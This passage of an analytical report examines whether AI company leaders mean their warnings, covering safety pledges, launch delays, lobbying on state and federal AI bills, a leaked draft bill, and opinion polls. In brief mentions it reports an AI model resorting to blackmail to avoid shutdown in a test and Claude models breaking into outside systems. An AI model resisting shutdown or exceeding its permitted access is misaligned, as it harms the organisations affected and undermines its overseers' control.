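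The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in 2023, and the company went on buying chips. If its computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total, less than the roughly 6% that Anthropic reported for its own safety work, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

OpenAI's leaders may not have been lying. Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, very likely meant to use the chips. But a company gives up little when it promises future resources, and the promise becomes hard to keep only later, when product teams want the same chips. OpenAI gained goodwill, and perhaps some recruits, well before it had to deliver.

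### Launches delayed and hurried

Companies have sometimes held back a finished model. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it had spent eight months on safety research and testing before launching GPT-4, partly because it feared setting off a race. Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022, and both companies have since withheld models they considered dangerous.

Anthropic was under more pressure when it delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. Days before the model was due to be released, members of the safety team worried that it could help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion. The testers offered to work through the night for 72 hours to keep to the schedule, but he told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week they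 concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

The story comes mostly from Amodei himself, who told it to a reporter profiling him, and the delay was short. It still shows him overruling an answer that most executives would have wanted to hear, when no outsider would have known if he had accepted it.

OpenAI has rushed its safety tests, according to some of its employees. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company squeezed the tests for GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, compared with six months for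 GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

A company can also avoid a delay by releasing a weaker product. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards passed questions on some risky topics to an older model. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this let it release the model "both safely and quickly", although the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests. They activated in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

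Anthropic still released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 after the summer's break-ins made it less sure of its own models. The *System Card* (2026) for the two models raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Anthropic published it on September 1, the same day it released the models.

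## Do companies support the laws that their warnings call for?

By early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all made some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals did. A law could remove that dependence by binding every company at once, so an executive who fears AI has good reason to want one. But someone without that fear might also want the law if it hurt smaller rivals more than their own company. Critics who suspect this motive accuse the companies of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the companies it regulates.

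Both kinds of executive can call for regulation in a speech. They are more likely to differ from each other when a legislature considers a particular bill, because a bill specifies who would have to pay.

### How a safety rule can favor a large company

The economist George Stigler made the classic case for this idea in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries more often seek regulation for their own benefit than have it imposed on them to protect the public, and that any industry with enough political power will use the state to keep newcomers out. One of his examples was the board that regulated American airlines. It had not allowed any new major carrier to start up since its creation in 1938.

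A law that raises costs for every AI company can still benefit a large one if it closes enough smaller rivals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law requires every AI company to spend $20 million a year on outside testing. That is 0.1% of sales for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 40% for a startup with $50 million, and the startup closes. If the large company picks up half of the startup's sales and keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar as profit, it gains $10 million a year, half of what it spends on testing. More than two such startups would have to close for it to come out ahead. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the startups survive and the large company spends $20 million without gaining any of their sales.

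A licensing requirement can shut out a newcomer more directly, because officials can refuse the license or take so long to decide that the newcomer runs out of money.

A law can also give a company an advantage over rivals its own size. Suppose the required tests cost $20 million, and one company already spends $18 million on them while a large competitor spends $5 million. The law would cost the first company another $2 million and its competitor another $15 million. An exemption for startups wouldn't change that.

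The capture theory predicts that companies will back rules that burden their rivals more than themselves, and will dislike exemptions for small companies. A company whose leaders are afraid of AI should be willing to back a law even if the company would bear most of the cost.

Smaller companies can also lose their exemptions over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a fixed threshold written for today's most advanced models will eventually cover smaller companies that may be unable to comply. He expects the cost of any expensive AI capability to fall about tenfold within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to build now would cost $1 million in two years, and a rule meant for the largest companies would apply to startups. Ball would rather regulate the leading companies than particular models.

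### Altman's license

At his Senate hearing in May 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency that would license AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards. This closely resembles the tool Stigler described. That same month, OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects should be free to build less capable models without burdensome licenses or audits. This exemption would have protected small companies only until their models were capable enough to compete with OpenAI's.

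OpenAI had meanwhile lobbied for lighter rules in Europe. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system. The planned AI Act placed its strictest duties on systems in that category. Eight days after the Senate hearing, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

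By May 2025 he had dropped the idea of a license. He told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to the Washington Post.

The capture theory fits the 2023 proposal but not what followed. If it were right, OpenAI would have pressed harder for licensing in 2025, when it was much bigger and had more to gain from keeping others out. Altman may have realized that officials could delay OpenAI's own releases. He may also have adapted to a new president who disliked regulation. Neither explanation suggests that he acted mainly out of fear of AI.

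### What the companies did about state laws

California's SB 1047 was the first big test in the United States. The 2024 bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or expensive modifications of them, so few startups would have had to comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such risks. This was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, though he turned against federal approval in 2025.

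Investors in startups opposed the bill too, partly because small companies build on models that large ones release for free. They feared that Meta, for example, would stop releasing such models if it could be liable for what others did with them. So even if an exemption spares small companies the paperwork, the law may still affect them.

Anthropic first asked for changes to the bill, including the removal of penalties for careless companies that had not yet caused harm. After legislators made many of those changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its drawbacks, though it was not certain. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that he had mixed feelings because rules written too early can miss the most important dangers. He says requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort under Anthropic's own voluntary policy. Musk supported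 the bill, although it would have covered xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

The following year, California passed a milder law, SB 53. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, protects whistleblowers, and makes the largest companies publish their safety frameworks. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic endorsed it, noting that it and other leading companies already did much of what the bill required. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had instead signed up to European or federal arrangements.

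Nathan Calvin is a lawyer at Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53. He said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August 2025 with a subpoena from OpenAI. In it, OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill. OpenAI said that the subpoena was part of its lawsuit with Musk and that it wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin found that hard to believe because the subpoena came weeks before the final votes on the bill.

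New York's RAISE Act ended up dividing the companies less. In June 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticized an early version as too broad and warned that it might hurt smaller companies. A company hoping to use the law to keep out competitors would have been unlikely to raise that objection. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version much closer to California's law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it.

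The companies have disagreed most about federal preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures. Republicans in Congress then proposed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft were pushing for it.

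Amodei opposed the freeze in a New York Times essay that June. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he asked Congress for transparency rules instead and cited a test in which Anthropic's newest model resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze from the bill.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
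| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Opposed | Sought changes, then leaned in favor | Google and Meta opposed; Musk in favor |
| Ten-year freeze on state laws (2025, defeated) | Had asked for relief from state laws | Opposed | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly in favor |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025, voluntary) | Signed | Signed | Google and Microsoft signed; Meta refused; xAI signed only the safety chapter |
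| California SB 53 (2025, enacted) | Sought other ways to comply | Endorsed | Meta called it a positive step after it passed |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, enacted) | Welcomed the final version | Criticized an early version, welcomed the final one | The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it |

No company in the table supported every measure that would have constrained it, but Anthropic came closest. OpenAI was most supportive of laws that had already passed or that required little beyond what it was already doing. Meta's record best matches what its leader says, since Zuckerberg has never claimed that catastrophe is likely.

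### What Amodei asked for in June

On June 10, 2026, Amodei went beyond transparency and proposed mandatory testing for AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared the most advanced models to airplanes, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. A government agency, or private evaluators that the government authorizes and inspects, would test the models for risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

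The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, or reverse its release. Amodei also wanted rules to stop officials from using this power arbitrarily or to favor their friends. He asked for strong security to prevent model theft, and for prompt reports of serious incidents. He thought stricter measures might be necessary if AI came to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than airplanes.

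Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's CEO wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing. He also supported wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference for people who have to take lower-paying jobs, and suggested that taxes on AI companies might help pay for a basic income. It would be odd for someone trying to profit from regulation to suggest taxing his own industry, though Anthropic would pay nothing until Congress passed such a tax.

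That day Anthropic also urged Congress not to override state AI laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law that dealt with catastrophic risks, according to *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026).

Two days after Amodei asked for a power to block models, the government used a different power to issue the order that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amodei had asked for independent tests and protection from arbitrary decisions, so Anthropic's objections to the order did not contradict his essay. The experience probably made the company more anxious about who would hold the power to block models.

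### The pacing essays

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps toward "pacing the frontier", which meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outsiders enough time to check. First, companies would give independent evaluators employee-like access to work inside them, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination in the second would be legally difficult without government support.

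The blogger Trent (2026) reported in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed the call for a slowdown within hours. Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, also described the call as gaining support among the leaders of the largest companies. Agreeing did not require any of them to slow down. Trent wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's slogan sounds statesmanlike but works as a barrier that protects the companies already in front.

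Trent's argument has some merit. If every company slows down equally, the leaders stay ahead, and Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Economists are wary when competitors ask for permission to limit their output together, because cartels also limit output. But a company that lags behind should dislike a deal that keeps it behind. Musk's endorsement therefore counts against the argument, unless he doubted that anyone would enforce the deal.

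Amodei published the second part on November 30, about a month before Democrats were to take control of Congress, as Stanton noted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Amodei now suggested a law with five elements:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test the models and audit the companies
- evaluators would work inside the companies
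- a speed limit would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- the government would help set the pace of the most advanced AI

The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

Such a law could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on its details. A waiting period most hurts the company with the strongest model, because that company has the most to gain from using the model in its research, and competitors can catch up while it waits. Anthropic was one of the two or three companies in that position. A requirement to host evaluators fits the capture theory better, since Anthropic had already started working with evaluators and its rivals would have to catch up.

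Amodei also gave up two things that a company seeking favorable regulation would normally want. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from lawsuits. Ball's plan, by contrast, would protect companies that volunteered for oversight from legal claims over their customers' misuse of AI. Lawsuits could be very expensive for a company whose models have already broken into other organizations' systems.

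The praise was thinner this time. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

### The bill that leaked

On October 16, six weeks before that essay, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government stop a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent and came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The danger would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

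The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model met these conditions, and no other agency could suspend the model. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that judges would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not require judges to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

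Anthropic took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California law, which uses them to define the dangers that companies must plan for and report. Anthropic was instead using them to limit when the government could act. Amodei said that the Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but that it convinced him the whole industry should slow down. Under Anthropic's limits, officials who had reached the same conclusion would have had to prove to a judge that something far worse was imminent before they could act.

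Under the draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department, which could not set standards for them. The companies they evaluated could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft was weaker than Amodei's June essay, in which he wanted the government to authorize and inspect private evaluators.

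The draft would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim writes that these included California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, the three laws that Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July, would have overridden much the same laws. But the FRONTIER Act set standards for evaluators, while Anthropic's draft also aimed to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, escaped models and automated AI research.

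Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company had written the draft because legislators wanted to see its ideas as a bill. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino promised to narrow the preemption clause and said it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds. He defended a role for the courts because officials could abuse the substantial power to halt a model, but agreed that the bar for using that power should not be so high that nobody ever did. He also said the draft would leave the government's national-security powers and export controls in place.

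Mowshowitz was not satisfied. He wants the government to be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it, because some mistakes with advanced AI could be irreversible. He thinks Anthropic chose to put its business interests first.

The draft would not have shut out small companies in the way Stigler described. Startups could easily have afforded its undemanding audits, and its high bar for blocking models would have protected every developer. Anthropic was mainly protecting itself from the government. After the Pentagon dispute and the order to switch off its models, it had reasons to do so that were unrelated to indifference to safety. But the draft would have been poor protection against the catastrophes Amodei describes.

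Calvin then compiled a list of charges against the company, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One concerned a letter to Congress about the incidents in which Claude had broken into outside systems. In it, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and were not evidence of misaligned goals, a claim it later walked back. The letter was more reassuring than what Anthropic's chief executive was telling the public.

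Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled both the letter and the draft better. In response to the wider charge, he listed decisions that had downsides for Anthropic, including its work on SB 53 when supporting regulation was politically dangerous. He said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of that law than California passed. In December, he said he had not read the draft bill and that his staff had gone beyond their assignment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

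If so, the draft is better evidence of how Anthropic behaves than of how afraid Amodei is, because the specialists who turn his essays into legal language may reasonably see limiting the company's risks as their job. Critics noticed the differences only because someone leaked the text.

### David Sacks's charge

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on AI. In October 2025, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg*, he used the phrase again about Amodei's November proposals.

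David Sacks went further after Coxon's resignation, suggesting that someone had "orchestrated" it (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But Coxon had given up Anthropic shares and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, which seems inconsistent with trying to help it. Sacks also told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that developers were responsible for making their products safe (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

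Sacks made a better argument when he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). Any of them could slow down on its own. They could reply that rivals would overtake a company that slowed down alone, and that an agreement among competitors to slow down might break antitrust law. A frightened company in a race would therefore ask for a law that bound everyone and keep building in the meantime. A cynical company would do the same, so the request alone cannot show whether the company making it is frightened or cynical.

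The charge that the laws Anthropic supports hurt startups is easier to check. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act place their main duties on very large companies. An analysis in Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier. Sacks could answer, as Ball does, that the thresholds may cover more companies over time, or that startups suffer when dozens of states each write their own rules. A single federal law would solve the second problem, and Anthropic says it would accept one if it is strong enough.

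People who want regulation can also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The leaked draft supports his concern, because legislators who adopted it unchanged would have passed an AI safety law that many safety advocates considered worse than the alternative already before Congress.

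### Campaign money

Industry money has mostly gone to candidates who favor lighter regulation. The largest AI group, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates. It wants a single national policy in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Anthropic backed an opposing group.

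| Donor | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's donors, including Andreessen Horowitz | About $125 million raised in 2025 | Opposing state-by-state regulation |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna | $25 million of that total | The same |
| Meta | About $65 million committed by February 2026 | Its own groups, backing AI-friendly candidates in state elections |
| Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 | Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards |

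The Brockmans gave their own money, not OpenAI's. Still, OpenAI's president was paying for a campaign against the sponsor of a safety law. OpenAI had welcomed that law two months before Anthropic made its donation. Brockman acknowledged the danger before Congress in 2018 and may think state laws are a bad way to deal with it, but Leading the Future has not put comparable effort into a strict federal law.

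Anthropic's donation put it on the opposite side from most of the industry's money and from the White House. But the donation was less than 0.1% of the $30 billion the company raised from investors the same month, so it is modest evidence of what Anthropic would give up.

The industry's groups outspent those favoring safety, but Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the industry's groups did poorly in the November midterms and the safety groups did well. It also thought that AI as an issue had decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures, so the results may owe more to a good year for Democrats than to either side's advertisements.

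### Which predictions fit?

Large AI companies' lobbying mostly doesn't fit the popular version of the capture theory, which holds that they spread fear to win rules that keep small competitors out. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal does fit, but he abandoned the idea within two years. Since then, the large companies have mostly tried to weaken, delay or override safety laws, which largely exempted small companies anyway. If OpenAI, Google and Meta had wanted regulation as a barrier, they could have asked California to cover more startups, but they asked for less regulation instead.

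A different kind of capture fits much better, in which companies use their influence to keep regulation weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might influence policy. The experts' main concern was that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems politicians discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned control of information.

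Seventeen interviews can show how influence might work, but not how often it succeeds. The researchers asked experts for their opinions and did not trace particular laws to particular lobbyists. Their findings still match the record since 2024 quite well. Warnings could matter most through agenda-setting, since a legislature that spends its session on extinction risk may have less time for discrimination or fraud, even if nobody planned that.

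Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that companies can head off regulation more subtly, by using safety techniques. When a company publishes its own evaluations and alignment methods, it encourages officials to rely on voluntary standards that the industry controls. Examples would be self-certified evaluators in a federal law and OpenAI's request that California accept other arrangements in place of the state's rules. OpenAI's request could also have an ordinary motive, since a company that operates in many places has reason to want one set of paperwork.

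Their argument has a weakness, because a company that does no safety testing would also escape oversight. Testing can be both useful and convenient, and outsiders need some of it before they can write sensible rules. Whether a technique replaces regulation depends on whether officials can check the results and act on them, and the leaked draft was weakest on those two points.

Anthropic's motives are the hardest to judge. It gained little from opposing the ten-year freeze and angered the administration by doing so. SB 53 required few changes at Anthropic, which already did most of what the law required, and may have burdened less careful rivals more. Its support for export controls, which deny advanced chips to Chinese companies, looks most like protection from competitors. But OpenAI would also benefit from those controls and, according to Mowshowitz, has stopped supporting them. Anthropic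 also loses customers by refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies.

The proposals of November 2026 are the hardest to explain as regulatory capture, because they would leave Anthropic open to stricter state laws and to lawsuits, and could delay its strongest models. But they are still only an essay. The last time Anthropic put its ideas into legal language, in the draft that leaked in October, it asked for federal rules that would override state laws and make its models hard to block.

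## Does the public believe the warnings and trust the people who give them?

Most Americans think AI might destroy humanity, and most distrust the people who run AI companies. Pollsters recorded both opinions in September 2026, in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. Someone can believe that AI is dangerous without trusting the people who build it to make it safe.

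### The polls of September 2026

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity, including 17% who called it "almost certain" and 20% who saw a "significant" risk. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Among 2024 voters, 70% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk.

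These answers can't be converted into a p(doom), because one person's "moderate" risk may be 5% and another's 40%. The 17% who chose "almost certain" were far more pessimistic than Hinton or Amodei, and some were probably expressing a general dislike of AI. Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, warned there in *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* (2026) against treating majority opinion on this subject as a good guide to reality.

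Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on September 30, found that 73% of people were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). When they had to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, although the news that month was mostly about rogue agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that most Americans did worry that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

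*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC. The survey ran from September 24 to 28 and used a panel recruited to represent the US population. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

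The share of people who want to stop AI development depends on the options pollsters give them. In the Politico poll, 48% said AI was "good enough" and that companies should pause development, while 31% wanted them to continue because of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% chose slowing down and 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. Some of the people who chose a pause in the Politico poll would probably have chosen a slowdown if it had been an option.

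### Sincere but not trusted

When Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon, many people treated his post as either a public relations disaster or calculated fear-based marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The wider public was less cynical. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents said AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26% said the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

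About a quarter chose neither answer. Michael Serazio thinks a warning can be sincere and still work as an advertisement, and someone who agrees with him doesn't fit neatly into either camp. The 26% therefore measures how many people think the leaders are pretending, not how many think the leaders benefit.

People can also believe the leaders are sincere without trusting them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", for a total of 74%. Only 3% had a lot of trust and 21% had some. Even if everyone in that trusting 24% also thinks the leaders are sincere, about another quarter of the population must think the leaders mean what they say but not trust them. This estimate is approximate because it combines two different polls.

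People have reasons to distrust AI companies that don't involve lying. In May, CBS News (2026) asked adults what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging people to use AI. 78% said the companies wanted to give themselves more power, and 78% said they wanted to replace human workers. But 71% said they wanted to make scientific and medical advances, so at least 49% attributed both a selfish and a public-spirited aim to them.

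The polling firm Slingshot Strategies asked 1,087 adults in March and April to answer open-ended questions aloud. It read them two of Musk's warnings, including one that AI is a much greater danger than nuclear warheads, and asked whether they trusted him to manage the risk. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) reports that the warnings impressed many respondents but that a majority did not trust him to manage the danger. Several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the thing he warned about. These answers may not apply to Altman or Amodei, because opinions of Musk are unusually strong and people's views of his chatbot depended mostly on what they already thought of him.

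The same respondents, across party lines, praised Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's demands, as the theory of costly signals would predict. But most respondents knew too little about the AI companies to tell them apart, and the interviewers had just described the refusal in favorable terms. The praise shows how people react when they hear about a sacrifice, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has won the public's trust.

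Few people want AI company leaders to decide what happens next. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a pause, technology companies came fourth among the groups that adults thought should determine how advanced AI develops, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations. Voters also said by 54% to 15% that technology chief executives should stay out of politics entirely, according to the Rainey Center's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*. That would keep executives from campaigning for the law that some of them say is the only way to make their industry safe.

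### Did the September warnings change opinion?

Differences in wording can make it hard to tell whether opinion changed between polls taken before and after September. Quinnipiac, for example, reported that 38% of Americans were "very concerned" in both March and September. The March question was about AI in general and the September question was about human survival, so the matching figures don't show that fear stayed the same.

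Quinnipiac has asked one question in the same form three times, most recently after the warnings. It asks whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives:

| Poll published | More harm than good | More good than harm | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The share expecting more harm rose by 11 points in the year before March 2026 and then hardly changed, despite the summer's break-ins and September's warnings. The two-point drop since March could easily be chance, because Quinnipiac University's March poll of 1,397 adults had a margin of error of 3.3 points.

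The question is a poor test of the warnings' effect, though, because it is about daily life. Someone whom Coxon persuaded that AI could kill everyone might still find it useful for writing emails. A question about extinction, asked in the same words before and after September, would be much more informative. In these results, opinion had generally worsened before the warnings, so the warnings did not cause that decline.

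Present harms explain the earlier change better. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. By March, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community, and 72% of opponents cited electricity costs. Fortune (2026) reports that three polling series showed opinion turning against data centers in February and March. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026, especially among young adults, after two years of improvement.

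An average can also stay steady while opinions shift sharply in opposite directions. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in August 2026, almost the same as in late 2024. Over that period, confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Similarly, Quinnipiac's total could have stayed the same because some people grew more afraid after September while others decided that the industry was exaggerating.

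### Why so few people vote on it

People can think AI will probably destroy humanity and still care more about other political issues. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026. It found that 27% thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

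About 2% of voters both thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and named it among their top issues, while 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. So about 7% of the people who expected extinction put AI among their top issues, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, and that difference may be due to rounding. Expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on how much priority voters gave it.

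Jain, the magazine's director of political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended it. Similarly, voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI.

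Helplessness is another possible reason. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, mentioned the film *Terminator* and then said there was nothing he could do to control AI. He worried most about losing his job to self-driving trucks. Some respondents may also agree that extinction is "likely" without having thought much about it, since they risk even less by answering a pollster than a chief executive does by giving a warning. People have to choose when asked about their top issues, so those answers are probably a better guide to how they vote.

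### How trust and fear affect support for regulation

In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) used a survey of 1,099 American adults to examine how people's fears and trust relate to the policies they support. The survey took place in the summer of 2023, and the sample matched the census on age, gender, race, education, income and region. Respondents answered questions about risk, such as whether AI was likely to cause human extinction, and about their trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself. They also said how strongly they supported slowing AI down or banning certain kinds, including AI smarter than humans.

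The table below shows how strongly each attitude was associated with support for these policies. A value of 0.5 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on the attitude (roughly, a typical distance from the average) were half a standard deviation more supportive. Negative values mean less support. The "alone" columns show the association for each attitude by itself, and the other columns show it among people who were alike in the remaining attitudes, demographics and exposure to AI.

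| Attitude | Slowing AI, alone | Slowing AI, others equal | Bans, alone | Bans, others equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

Fear matters most in whether people support slowing AI down or banning it. People who trusted AI companies were less keen to slow AI down, perhaps because they expected the companies to regulate themselves. Trust in companies made no clear difference to support for bans after the researchers accounted for perceived risk.

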